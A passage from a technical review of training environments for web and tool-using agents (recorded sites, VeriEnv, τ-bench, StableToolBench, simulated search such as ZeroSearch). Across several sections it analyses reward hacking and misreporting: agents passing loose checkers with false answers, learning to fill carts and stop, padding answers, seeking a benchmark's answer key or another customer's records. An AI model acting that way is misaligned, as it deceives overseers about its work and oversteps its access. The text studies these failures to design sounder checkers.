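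A developer can also use a recording as the plan for a working site. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) captures a real site's pages and what changes after each action, then has a model write a local site that behaves the same way. A second model checks the result and sends the first back to the real site if the evidence is incomplete. On five sites, the rebuilt versions looked closer to the originals than copies made with human help. However, they passed fewer functional tests (63.3% against 76.7%), so visual accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent can use the site.

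### When no record matches

An agent will eventually send a request that has no recorded response. The developer can return an error, return the nearest recorded match, or fetch the response from the live web.

When the agent makes a request that wasn't recorded, Srivastava and colleagues' server returns an error. This keeps the copy offline and never shows the agent a wrong page, but it can penalise the agent for a sensible choice. If the recording covers sorting flights by price but not filtering them by airline, an agent that filters may fail, and training then pushes it towards the recorded route. Kar and colleagues reduce this problem by letting their judge label an attempt a "website failure" if, for example, a page stays blank or a button doesn't respond. They drop such attempts from training. But if the judge doesn't recognise that the agent was making reasonable progress, the attempt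 counts as the agent's failure.

Returning the nearest match lets the agent continue while keeping the copy offline. But the match may be wrong, as in the flight example, where the agent asks for one date and sees another. Weblica reduces this risk by trying looser matches only after stricter ones fail.

*WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), a system for training agents that search with text and images, stores the results of live web searches and reuses them when an agent repeats a request. It removes small differences between requests before comparing them. Requests without a stored match go to a live search service. Reusing results is mainly meant to save time, because slow searches hold up training, and the live connection keeps the results current.

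The system answers a request from its store if an earlier attempt already made it, and sends new requests to the live internet. The new requests matter most to a developer who wants a sealed environment, because an agent looking for something its task didn't supply, such as a benchmark's answer key, is likely to send one. The system also stores successful live responses, so if one attempt finds the answer key, later attempts could get it from the store even after the developer closes the connection.

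On a recorded shop, live fetching could also cause real purchases. If the agent orders a red kettle and the recording has no matching response, the tool would forward the order to the real shop. A developer could forward only GET requests, which normally just fetch pages, but the agent could still send a message to an outside server because the address of a GET request can include text the agent has typed.

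## Websites written by coding agents for training

A coding agent can write a copy of a website from a few screenshots in an hour or two of computing time. Unlike a recording, the copy has a working server. But coding agents make mistakes, and a team that generates a hundred sites is unlikely to test every button by hand.

The sites that Kar and colleagues generated for Weblica store changes in the browser. VeriEnv, which Chae and colleagues described in March 2026, gives each site its own server and database. Language models also write the tasks and the checkers.

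### How VeriEnv rebuilds a site

Chae and colleagues took their target sites from the lists in Mind2Web and Online-Mind2Web. They gave GPT-5.2 screenshots of each site and ran it in Cursor, a program in which a model can edit files and run commands. The model first described the screenshots, then wrote the application code and filled a database with realistic records. It also wrote a small Python library that lets other programs search the site's data or log in without using the web pages. Finally, it wrote one script to start the site and another to reset it.

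Screenshots only show how a site looks, so the coding agent has to guess how it works. Once the first version runs, the agent opens it in a browser, clicks through it, compares it with the screenshots, writes bug reports and works through them. On a copy of the site of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, it found that the home page lacked several sections, that signed-in customers couldn't see their orders because the login didn't last, and that the reset script sometimes left the old site running, which could break the next one. The missing sections would have mattered little in training, but the other two faults would have ruined episodes.

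The whole process, including writing the tasks, takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site on average. Kourabi and Patel report that one copy built by hired developers costs $20,000, which would pay for more than 5,000 generated sites, although the developers' copy probably works better.

Chae and colleagues report 149 sites and 7,400 tasks in total. Their failure analysis starts from 136 sites, of which 39 failed, and they trained on the other 97. They don't explain how these figures relate. Common causes of failure were missing start scripts and failed task generation. Some sites also interfered with each other because more than 100 ran on one server and competed for the same network ports. Sites that depend on video, such as YouTube, are harder to rebuild, and the team suggests filling them with sample clips.

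### An apartment search and its checker

For each site, a language model writes 50 tasks, each with a validation program that uses the Python interface. In one task, on a copy of Apartments.com, the agent must sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, by price from low to high and give the first listing's name and minimum monthly rent.

The validation program queries the interface for the cheapest listing in Columbus and returns its name and rent. If the query works, the question can be answered from the site, and the result becomes the stored answer. In the team's worked example, the checker requires the agent's answer to include "Reed-Hill Apartments". The agent has to find the listing through the web pages because it has no access to the interface, which would return the answer in one call.

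The same task appears again in a list of samples with a different answer, "The Charles at Bexley" and "2938". Chae and colleagues don't comment on the change, but they describe a fault that would explain it. Some reset scripts refill the database with random data without reusing the same seed, the starting number that determines a random generator's output. After such a reset, the site may list different apartments while the checker still expects the old answer.

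Some of the stored data is also odd. On the copy of Epicurious, a recipe site, the right answer for the cuisine of a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake is "Korean". This probably does no harm and may even help, because the agent has to read the page instead of guessing.

The loose text checks are a bigger problem. On a pet adoption site, the agent has to filter for cats and report the number of results, and the checker requires the answer to include "2". If the checker compares plain text, "12" and "20" would also pass. On the copy of Best Buy, an electronics shop, the agent has to sign in, save two specified products and report how many items it has saved. The checker accepts only "2", so an agent could pass by giving that answer without saving anything.

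Checking the saved items would catch this. Chae and colleagues describe their validation programs as reading the database at the end of an episode, but all 30 of the sample checkers they list compare only the agent's answer. Their instructions to the task-writing model also allow other checks, such as on the page address, but none of the samples uses one.

### What four human raters found

Chae and colleagues had four computer science graduate students test 30 samples, with two raters on each. The raters found that search worked 81% of the time, filters 88%, sign-up 94%, login 95%, and navigation and forms 100%. The team reports 90% overall. The sites looked convincing, averaging 4.7 out of 5 for appearance. An agent could carry out 90% of the tasks as written, but only 76% of the checkers correctly detected whether a task was complete.

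With so few samples, the true share of VeriEnv's checkers that are correct could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. The GPT-4o judge that Weblica used agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Weblica's is for single verdicts and VeriEnv's is for whole checkers, but VeriEnv's rule-based checkers don't look clearly more accurate than a model's judgement.

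Chae and colleagues reply that most of the errors came from the random resets, and that rerunning the validation programs reliably finds and fixes them. This should work for outdated answers, because the program looks up the new first listing. It wouldn't fix the Best Buy checker, which would still accept "2" from an agent that had saved nothing.

They also argue that the checkers remain useful because they follow fixed rules and give the same verdict every time. Fixed rules do make mistakes easier to trace, but a checker that wrongly fails a correct answer will fail it every time, so more attempts don't average out the error.

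### Training on the rebuilt sites

Chae and colleagues trained two small open models with rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates only its successful attempts, rather than full reinforcement learning. They compared VeriEnv with Agent Data Protocol (ADP), a collection that merges existing sets of agent training data. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The Online-Mind2Web scores cover the 220 live-site tasks the team kept.

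| Model and test | Before training | Trained on ADP | Trained on VeriEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebArena-Lite | 7.88 | 6.06 | 13.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebArena-Lite | 3.03 | 9.09 | 12.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, Online-Mind2Web | 13.18 | 11.36 | 20.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Online-Mind2Web | 11.36 | 24.09 | 24.55 |

On WebArena-Lite, Qwen gained 6.06 percentage points and Llama gained 9.70. The team's text gives Llama's gain as 9.09 points, probably by mistake, since that is the score of the version trained on ADP. The gains amount to about 10 and 16 extra tasks out of 165, and both models started from very low scores. GPT-4o scored 31.52% without this training.

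On live sites, Llama did about as well after training on ADP as after training on VeriEnv. Chae and colleagues point out that ADP includes data from Mind2Web, which resembles the test, while they excluded the test's sites from VeriEnv's training. Qwen did worse on the hard tasks after training on VeriEnv (6.98% against 11.63%), a difference of only about two tasks. A language model judged this test, so the scores depend on the kind of checker that VeriEnv was meant to replace.

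In another experiment, the team built copies of WebArena sites, trained agents only on the copies, one site at a time, and used the originals as stand-ins for real services. The agents improved over several rounds on all three kinds of site tested, with the largest gains on the shop and its admin panel. They also improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that uses the original sites and has a language model judge the attempts.

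Chae and colleagues argue that a copy of a website is closer to the real site than a robot simulator is to the physical world, as long as the copy reproduces the site's functions. Their experiment is a fairly easy test of that claim because it uses WebArena's shop, which is itself a replica and doesn't block bots or change its prices.

Agents also did better as the team added more sites, but each new site brings its own tasks, so the model probably saw more examples as well as more variety. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *CUA-GYM*. They trained a Qwen model to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 3,000 examples from 10 environments, 3,000 from 80, or 6,000 from 80. They tested it on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks.

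Going from 10 environments to 80 with the same number of examples helped modestly, and doubling the examples helped much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that variety brings gains that extra examples can't replace, but they didn't do the run needed to show this, with 6,000 examples from 10 environments.

### Defects that make a task impossible

VeriEnv's raters tested sites that the coding agent had already debugged. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026) examined 500 sites that language models generated without that step, in six areas including shopping, banking and healthcare. The sites had an average of 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

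The researchers sort the defects into four kinds. A structural defect is a broken part of the site, such as a checkout link that leads nowhere. A semantic defect is wrong content, such as a price field that shows "TBD". A consistency defect is a contradiction, such as a product that costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page. A feasibility defect is the absence of something the task needs, such as a working "Add to cart" button. Semantic defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to make a task impossible.

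One generated shop had several defects at once. The task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order.

| Part of the task | Fault in the generated shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the cart | The cart page was missing | Add the page and link it to the product and checkout pages |
| Staying under $30 | The mouse cost $24.99 in the list but $34.99 on its own page | Show the database price, $24.99, everywhere |
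| Adding the mouse | The button changed the page but not the stored cart | Make the button update the stored cart |
| Placing the order | No button could mark the order as placed | Add a "place order" step that changes the order's status |

An agent could have made every right choice in this shop and still failed, because the checker required an order marked as placed and the site had no way to mark an order that way.

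### Finding and repairing the defects

Ordinary code first checks that links lead to real pages, that an agent can reach each page from the home page, and that each displayed value comes from a field in the database. Four GPT-4 agents then look for subtler faults in structure, content, consistency and feasibility. When one of them finds a defect, it alerts the others whose checks the defect could affect. For example, if one reports a broken link, the feasibility agent re-checks the tasks that depend on that link.

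To decide what to repair first, the software gives each defect a score:

score = λ₁ × severity + λ₂ × log(1 + dependents) + λ₃ × scope − λ₄ × cost

Here "dependents" is the number of other defects that depend on this one, "scope" is the number of pages and tasks it affects, and "cost" is an estimate of how complex the repair is. The λ values are fixed weights. A missing cart page scores high because nobody can check out without it. The software changes only the parts named in the report, rechecks them and the neighbouring pages, and moves on to the next defect.

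The repairs stop when no serious defects remain and every task has at least one working route. To find a route, a program starts from the task's opening state, tries the available actions and continues from each result until the checker accepts the state or the search reaches a step limit. Finding a route shows that an agent can satisfy the checker, but not that the checker tests for the right outcome. If the mouse checker ignored the price, a route that buys a $90 mouse would count as working.

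After the repairs, 94.8% of tasks could be completed, and the average number of defects per site fell from 12.4 to 3.3. People's success rate on the tasks rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. The process took 18 minutes per site. Ordinary code checks alone raised the share of tasks that could be completed to only 53.2%, and a single GPT-4 agent looking for every kind of defect raised it to 70.4%. A reduced version of the full method reached 87.4% with about the same amount of model use as the single agent, so the gain doesn't come only from using the model more.

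Because the same kind of search had guided the repairs, the researchers wrote a separate search program, which found routes for 92.9% of tasks. They then replayed 240 tasks by hand and judged 91.7% possible. These results support the main figure, although the people checking the tasks had also designed the method.

### What the repairs did for training

The researchers trained a very small model, with fewer than 10 million parameters, to choose among the buttons, links and text boxes on a page. They used PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and gave a reward after every action:

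reward = C + 0.5 × (Ψ′ − Ψ) − 0.2 × ε − 0.01

C is 1 if the action completes the task and 0 otherwise. Ψ is the share of the task's conditions that held before the action, and Ψ′ is the share that hold after it. ε is 1 if the site rejects a change to its database. The last term is a small penalty for every step.

Suppose the mouse task has five equally weighted conditions, and one is that the mouse is in the cart. Adding the mouse raises Ψ by 0.2, so the agent's reward is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09. Removing it gives a reward of −0.11, so the agent can't gain reward by adding and removing the mouse. Placing the order meets the last condition and completes the task, for a reward of 1.09.

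These sites can penalize the agent unfairly for a correct click. During training, a language model takes the place of the ordinary server code that would update the database. When the agent clicks a button such as "Place order", the model proposes a change, and a validator accepts it only if it follows the site's rules. If the model's proposal breaks a rule, the agent loses 0.2. This is probably a small problem in the finished sites, where 2.8% of updates broke a rule, but it would be a large one without the repairs, since the rate on the raw sites was 18.7%.

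The model trained on repaired sites completed 58.7% of tasks on generated sites it hadn't seen. Without the feasibility agent, the rate fell to 38.5%. It fell to 42.6% when the model got a reward only for finishing, and to 48.1% when the software accepted database changes without validating them.

The researchers also put defects back into repaired sites, one type at a time, and trained the same model on each version. Missing submit buttons and forms that the agent couldn't open did the most damage. Strange content was more common in the raw sites but often did little harm. A team with limited time should therefore fix the steps that tasks depend on before making the text more realistic.

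The full method also beat training on raw sites on outside tests. The score rose from 12.4% to 18.6% on 180 WebArena tasks, from 29.6% to 43.8% on WebShop, and from 38.9% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++, a set of short browser exercises. Part of the gain came from the step-by-step reward, since training on repaired sites with a reward only for finishing gave a WebArena score of 14.7%. The small model also beat GPT-4 on all three tests, but GPT-4 is an old model and was given only the page's text.

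### Two other ways to generate sites

CUA-Gym-Hub, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, has 94 web applications built by three agents. A planning agent researches a real product and writes a specification of its features, data and layout. A building agent writes the application, and a testing agent tries every button and field in a browser and sends back anything that differs from the specification. A written specification should make missing functions easier to notice than the screenshots that VeriEnv's coding agent compares its work with, but the testing agent can't catch a function that the planning agent left out. Each application lets the trainer load a starting state, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox for one task and a backlog for another. The team trained two Qwen models on tasks from these applications and 16 desktop programs. One model's WebArena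 score rose from 40.8% to 44.5%, and the other's rose from 54.0% to 56.0%. These are single runs, so the gains could be chance, especially the smaller one.

In *WebFactory*, Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026) generated only ten sites and put more effort into the tasks. When a language model wrote 80 tasks without information about the sites, only 31.3% could be carried out, compared with 86.3% of 80 tasks written with a map of each site's pages and access to its data. An OpenAI agent then completed the tasks, and the team used the recorded attempts to train a model with 3 billion parameters. The reward compares each action with the recorded one, so the model gets no credit for clicking a different button that would also have worked. On 90 tasks on the live sites of Amazon, Airbnb and Booking, the trained model averaged 53.4%, compared with 20.4% before training and 37.0% for a similar model trained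 on human-labelled data.

### What a wrong checker or a broken button teaches

Suppose a reset has changed the apartment listings, so that The Charles at Bexley now comes first while the checker still looks for Reed-Hill Apartments. An agent that sorts the listings and reports the first one fails. An agent that skips the sorting and lists every apartment on the page passes, because the list includes Reed-Hill. Rejection fine-tuning would discard the correct attempt and train the model on the list. With GRPO, the update would also make the correct behaviour less likely.

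A broken button does less harm if the checker is sound. If nobody can place the order, every attempt at the mouse task fails and the model learns nothing, so the developer only wastes computing time. Rewards for partial progress can make a broken button more harmful. Under the PPO reward above, an agent can still earn 0.09 for putting the mouse in the cart, so training on a shop with no working checkout can teach it to fill carts and stop. The researchers found that step-by-step rewards gave only limited gains on unrepaired sites, and that some attempts there scored high on progress without completing the task.

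The worst case is a broken button combined with a loose checker. If the "save" button on the Best Buy copy didn't work, an agent that honestly reported having no saved items would fail, while one that answered "2" without looking would pass. Every successful attempt would then be a false report, and the model would learn only from those.

WebFactory's reward for answers is also loose. Fan and colleagues accept an answer if its F1 score, which measures text overlap with the stored answer, is at least 0.5. One of their example questions asks for a café's weekend hours. If the stored answer were "8 am to 10 pm", the answer "8 am to 6 pm" would share four of its five words, score 0.8 and pass with the wrong closing time. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their reward with alternatives.

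Wang and colleagues have one agent write scripts that set up the starting and finished states of a task. Another agent, which can't see those scripts, writes the checker from the task description. They use separate agents because one that does both jobs tends to write a checker that looks for the steps it used to build the finished state. In VeriEnv, the validation program uses an interface to the same site that the agent will visit, so a bug in the site can also make a task's stored answer wrong. For example, if the site sorted prices as text, $10,500 would come before $2,938, and a task that asked for the cheapest apartment would have the wrong stored answer.

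The checker must score the finished state 1 and the starting state 0. Software also scans the checker's code for fake checks, such as a line that sets "chart_verified" to true without looking at the chart, or a comment describing a check the code doesn't perform. The agents get up to five rounds to fix a task before the team drops it.

A checker can pass both of these tests and still accept a wrong result. If the task is to buy one black kettle, the tests cover a state with no order and a state with the right order, but not one with an order for two red kettles. To find such errors, Wang and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each task several times, and compare the checker's scores with those of a second model that looks at the final screenshot. If the two disagree too much, they have the checker revised. They also remove tasks that Claude never completes, which excludes impossible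 tasks but probably also some that are merely hard.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some loose checks may remain, and that their checkers examine only the final state. An agent asked to correct one phone number in an address book could delete all the contacts and retype them with the right number, and it would get the same reward as for a simple edit.

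## Mocked APIs and simulated search engines

An agent that handles refunds for a shop may work by calling functions that look up an order, cancel it or send money back, without ever opening the shop's web pages. In a mocked service, these functions keep the names, arguments and error messages of the real ones but read and write a local database.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents on two mocked services: a shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The team designed the functions and rules by hand, as simplified versions of real ones, and had GPT-4 write the code that fills the databases. Seven of the shop's 15 functions change its database. The agent also gets a written policy that tells it, for example, to get a clear "yes" from the customer before changing an order.

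### Exchanging a keyboard and a thermostat

In one task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order he has received for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. A second language model plays Rossi. Its instructions list his preferences, including which keyboard he would accept if the shop doesn't have the one he wants. The agent can't see these instructions, so it has to ask Rossi what he wants.

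Once Rossi has agreed to the details, the agent should make a single call to the exchange function, specifying the order, the two old items, the two new ones and the card to use for any price difference. The function first checks that the order exists and that its status is "delivered". It then checks that the new items are in stock and are versions of the same products, and that the card belongs to Rossi. If a check fails, it returns a message such as "Error: payment method not found" and changes nothing. Otherwise it updates the order.

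| Field in Rossi's order | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Status | delivered | exchange requested |
| Items to send back | none | 1151293680, 4983901480 |
| Replacement items | none | 7706410293, 7747408585 |
| Card for the difference | none | credit_card_9513926 |
| Price difference | none | Price of the new items minus price of the old ones |

GPT-4o failed this task because it exchanged one item first. The shop allows only one exchange per order, and the first exchange changed the order's status, so the other item could no longer be exchanged.

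When the conversation ends, a checker computes the reward as r = r_action × r_output, each 0 or 1. r_action is 1 only if the whole database is identical to the one that the correct calls would produce. r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed. In another task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only the return or the exchange, and she wants whichever saves her more, so the agent must tell her how much each would save (54.04 and 41.64 dollars) and then return the bottle.

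### What an exact match catches and misses

Requiring the whole database to match exactly penalises unrequested changes, so the developer doesn't have to predict which side effects an agent might cause. If the agent exchanges Rossi's items correctly but also changes his home address, the episode scores zero, whereas a checker that read only the order would pass it.

However, the comparison covers only the final state. An agent could change the address and then change it back, or look up another customer's orders, because reading doesn't change the database. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that returns an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the policy but still earns the reward.

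An exact match also requires each task to have only one correct outcome. If Rossi's instructions didn't say which card to use, the simulated customer might choose different ones in different episodes, and the checker would mark some correct exchanges as failures. The team ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and rewrote unclear instructions. Even so, they traced 4 of the 40 GPT-4o failures they examined to typos or ambiguity in the instructions. Checking this way is practical for 165 tasks but laborious for the thousands that training needs.

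The airline's functions leave the agent to enforce some rules. For example, the policy forbids changing a basic economy flight, but the function makes the change if asked. The call succeeds, but the agent gets no reward. This tests whether agents follow written rules, although a real booking system would probably refuse the change. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions lowered its airline score from 33.2% to 10.8%, but its shop score only from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because common sense covers most of the shop's rules.

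Yao and colleagues also measured pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. GPT-4o's pass^8 in the shop was below 25%. It would have been about 2% (0.612 to the eighth power) if GPT-4o had found every task equally hard, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. Some later models did better, but not all. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the airline tasks with one general-purpose set-up, and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% of the tasks and GPT-5 30%.

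### Simulated customers

When GPT-4 played the simulated customer, each shop task cost $0.23 for the customer and $0.38 for the agent. Running 64 attempts at one task would cost about $15 for the customer alone. But the customer words the request differently each time, so the agent can't learn one fixed conversation.

The simulated customers also make mistakes. In one episode, the customer approved a lamp that didn't fit the request because the agent had recommended it. Yao and colleagues say real customers make such mistakes too. But if simulated customers are more agreeable than people, training with them may teach an agent to recommend things carelessly.

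Two studies used τ-bench to compare simulated customers with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people and models play the customer in the same 165 tasks and measured how their behaviour differed.

Developers use simulated customers in training as well as testing. *MUA-RL* (2025) uses them to train agents with reinforcement learning, then evaluates the agents on τ-bench and its successor, which adds 114 telecom tasks. In these tasks, the simulated customer can also call functions, as a real customer might change a phone's settings during a support call.

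### Real APIs that stopped working

ToolBench, an earlier benchmark, connected agents to thousands of real online APIs. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) retested these APIs in *StableToolBench* and found that only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was no longer available, and some because it rejected the benchmark's access key. The agents they retested scored lower than in the published results.

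ToolBench's judge was also unstable. GPT-3.5 classified each task as solvable or unsolvable, and the agent automatically passed any task classified as unsolvable. Guo and colleagues ran two prompting methods three times each on the same 200 tasks. The judge classified 151 to 168 tasks as solvable in runs with one method, but only 116 to 132 with the other. The second method's higher scores therefore came mostly from tasks classified as unsolvable. In training, such a rule would reward an agent for making a task look unsolvable.

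Guo and colleagues replaced the direct connection with a server that answers each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same function with the same arguments.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the API's documentation and up to five stored examples.

The server saves the new response, so the next identical call gets the same answer. By February 2024 it had stored about 165,000 responses. These covered 96.5% to 97.0% of the calls made by older models, whose earlier runs had helped fill the store. For newer models, they covered 75.8% to 91.4%. When the team disabled half of the working tools, the agents' scores barely changed.

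The team also showed three people 70 pairs of real and simulated responses and asked which looked more like a real one. They couldn't reliably tell them apart and favoured the simulated responses. In a separate check of 50 simulated responses, a person judged that 90% reasonably followed the documentation.

Guo and colleagues argue that a simulated weather service needs to return only a plausible temperature, not today's real one. That holds when testing whether an agent can call a weather API, but not when a checker compares the agent's answer with the true temperature. StableToolBench instead uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge the answers, and the model agreed with people on 74% of a sample of 50.

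Like a recording, the simulator has no database. If an agent books a table with one function and lists its bookings with another, the new booking may be missing from the list. In the mocked shop, both functions would use the same record.

The second step leaves StableToolBench's server unsealed, with the same risks as live fetching on a recorded site. A developer could remove that step and rely on a simulator. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trains a model to imitate more than 7,000 real APIs. Using this model as the simulator also addresses Guo and colleagues' worry that updates to a commercial model could change the simulator's behaviour.

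### Searching a fixed collection

Research agents call search more than any other service, and training them on a live search engine is expensive because it charges for every query. One substitute is to have agents search a fixed collection of documents on the trainer's own machines.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to search a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. The model reasons about a question and writes a search query between two markers. When software detects the closing marker, it finds the three most relevant passages and adds them to the text. The model then writes another query or a final answer. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the stored one, ignoring small differences such as formatting, and 0 otherwise.

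The text now contains passages the model didn't write, and the training update skips them because it would otherwise also adjust the model's tendency to produce Wikipedia text. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% on seven sets of questions when the update skipped these passages, compared with 34.3% when it didn't. The same size of model scored 30.4% when it was simply given passages found with the original question.

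These tests used the same Wikipedia copy as the training, so they don't show how well the model would use a live search engine. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compared two agents that search with text and images, one trained on a local Wikipedia collection and the other on live Google results, with otherwise identical settings. The agent trained on live search was 1.88 percentage points more accurate on average across five test sets, but local training was 13.1 times faster. Training lasted only a single pass through the data, so a longer run could widen or close the accuracy gap.

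A fixed collection, like a recording, can lack a page that the agent needs, and the developer then can't tell whether the agent or the collection caused the failure. *OpenResearcher* (2026) reduces this problem by searching the live web once for each of about 6,000 questions before the agent starts. Each query includes both the question and the correct answer, which makes the search more likely to find a page that supports the answer. *OpenResearcher* then mixes these pages with 15 million others, so the agent still has to find them. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) also fetches pages in advance, using search queries written by GPT, and adds Wikipedia.

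*SearchGym* (2026) trains agents on simulated offline search and reports that they work well on the real web. It puts the search charges for a rival agent trained on the live web at over $500. That is a small sum for a large lab, but a developer pays it again for each new run.

### A fixed collection for testing

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed collection of web pages to make tests of search agents comparable. They started with the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, the benchmark whose answers an OpenAI agent looked for in September 2026. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. They dropped 124 questions because o3 gave no usable evidence and 137 more because they couldn't download all the pages. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the rest, and 830 questions remained.

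The collection also needs wrong pages that look promising, so the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler searches and kept the pages Google returned for them. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting pages and 76 misleading ones per question.

An agent's score depends heavily on the program that searches the collection. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with a language model that compares meanings. With the same change, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 15.5% to 36.1%. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% when it was given all the supporting pages directly, so the collection contains the evidence. A developer who trains an agent on a fixed collection with a poor search program may be giving it a much harder task than the live web would.

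The 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 answered only 10.4% of questions correctly with the better search program, the same as the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B. Both made fewer than two searches per question, while GPT-5 made more than 20. Search-R1's training questions usually need only one or two searches, and it apparently hadn't learned to keep searching. *CAFE* (2026) reports a similar limit for a smaller model, whose exact-match score on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 4.4% to 7.7% with search training.

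Scores on BrowseComp-Plus aren't directly comparable with scores on the original benchmark with live search. Its 830 questions are those for which o3 or the students could find complete evidence, so they may be easier than the full set. The collection is also tiny compared with the web. To test the effect of size, Chen and colleagues added millions of other pages, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. They describe the larger collection as ten times the size of the original, but it is almost a hundred times. With the better search program, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. The ranking of the search programs didn't change, but the team tested only weak agents, so the effect of the larger collection on GPT-5's score is unknown.

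By late 2026, researchers were testing agents on much larger fixed collections. *CORE* (2026) evaluates its search method on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, both with the original 100,195 documents and with a collection of 553 million web documents. It also uses 232 BrowseComp-style questions with about 6.1 million Wikipedia articles. The largest collection was gathered without reference to the questions, so agents have to work with whatever it contains.

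### A language model as the search engine

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced retrieved documents with text from a second language model, which writes five short search results for each query the agent sends during training. The team at Alibaba first fine-tuned this simulator on real search results that another model had labelled as useful or noisy. Changing one word in the simulator's instructions then determines whether the results it writes help answer the question.

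Training starts with mostly useful results and gets harder. The probability that a search returns noisy results at training step i of m is:

p = p_start + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (p_end − p_start)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability p rises from 0 (p_start) to 0.75 (p_end). Halfway through training, 4^0.5 is 2, so a third of the increase has happened and p is 0.25. This schedule beat a fixed probability of 0.5 by 1.2 to 1.9 points in the two models tested.

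The team first rewarded the model for matching the stored answer, but it learned to write very long answers that were more likely to include the right one. They then switched to the F1 score, a measure of text overlap that WebFactory also uses. It divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both answers, so extra words reduce the reward. If the stored answer is "London", "London, England" scores 0.67.

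For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained the same models with Google search. They call this method Search-R1, although Jin and colleagues trained their Search-R1 models on Wikipedia. At test time, every model used Google. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven sets of questions. Sun's team estimated the costs for about 64,000 searches in a 12-hour run with a 7-billion-parameter model.

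| Search engine in training | Average score (%) | Cost of searches |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 3 billion parameters | 30.47 | $17.70 |
| Simulator, 7 billion parameters | 33.53 | $35.40 |
| Simulator, 14 billion parameters | 34.47 | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.81 | $586.70 |

The largest simulator cost about an eighth as much as Google and scored slightly better. It also scored 0.5 to 3.6 points higher in the other five comparisons, which used different models. It didn't score higher on every set of questions, and the results give no range for repeated runs, so they suggest only that simulated search was about as good as live search for these questions. The questions are simple by current standards, and a typical one asks where a singer's father was born.

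The simulator's instructions contain the correct answer, which gives it a large advantage over a real search engine and helps explain how it can train an agent so well without storing any web pages. As a result, the method works only for questions whose answers the developer already has, and the useful results the agent sees in training nearly always agree with the checker.

The simulator's published examples contain other invented details. For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, its results correctly name Tom Dumoulin but put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third place. For a question about the sequel to the novel *The Alienist*, they give the correct title, *The Angel of Darkness*, but one result dates the book to 2018 and another to 1994. It came out in 1997. These errors don't affect the reward because the checker looks only at the name or title. An agent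 that checked dates across its sources would earn no extra reward and might reject the correct answer.

### When a model plays the whole service

A model can simulate almost any service, and it can answer requests that a recording or a hand-written function doesn't cover. For example, if an agent asks the mocked shop for a gift receipt and no function handles that request, a model simulating the shop would write the receipt.

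The same flexibility makes a model an unreliable simulator. If Mei Davis's agent requests a refund for an order number that doesn't exist, the code in the mocked shop finds no such order and returns an error. A model simulating the shop might invent the order and refund it. It might also approve a second refund for the same bottle because the first is no longer in the part of the conversation it can see, or refund $540.40 instead of $54.04. An agent might even get another customer's records or administrator access by asking confidently, and training would then reinforce such requests.

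In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, a validator rejected almost a fifth of the database changes that a language model proposed on the unrepaired sites. When a language model alone simulates a service, no validator checks its output.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated worlds for agents, contrasts a model that predicts each response with one that writes code once to produce all the responses. The code runs the same way every time, so a developer can test it and reproduce an episode exactly. It can still be wrong, as it was on many of the generated sites, but a developer can find and fix the mistake. Researchers have also begun to measure how well models predict responses. *World Agent* (2026) is a benchmark in which the model has to keep an existing world running instead of building one or acting in it.

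### Code for the rules, a model for the text

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, divide the work between code and a model. Code holds the facts that must stay consistent, such as what a player owns and which doors are locked. A language model writes the descriptions and stories. They call the first part physics (P) and the second imagination (I). When an agent takes action a, the two change in a fixed order:

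1. P′ = f(P, a), where f is ordinary code
2. I′ ~ M(P′), which means that the model M writes new text based on the updated facts

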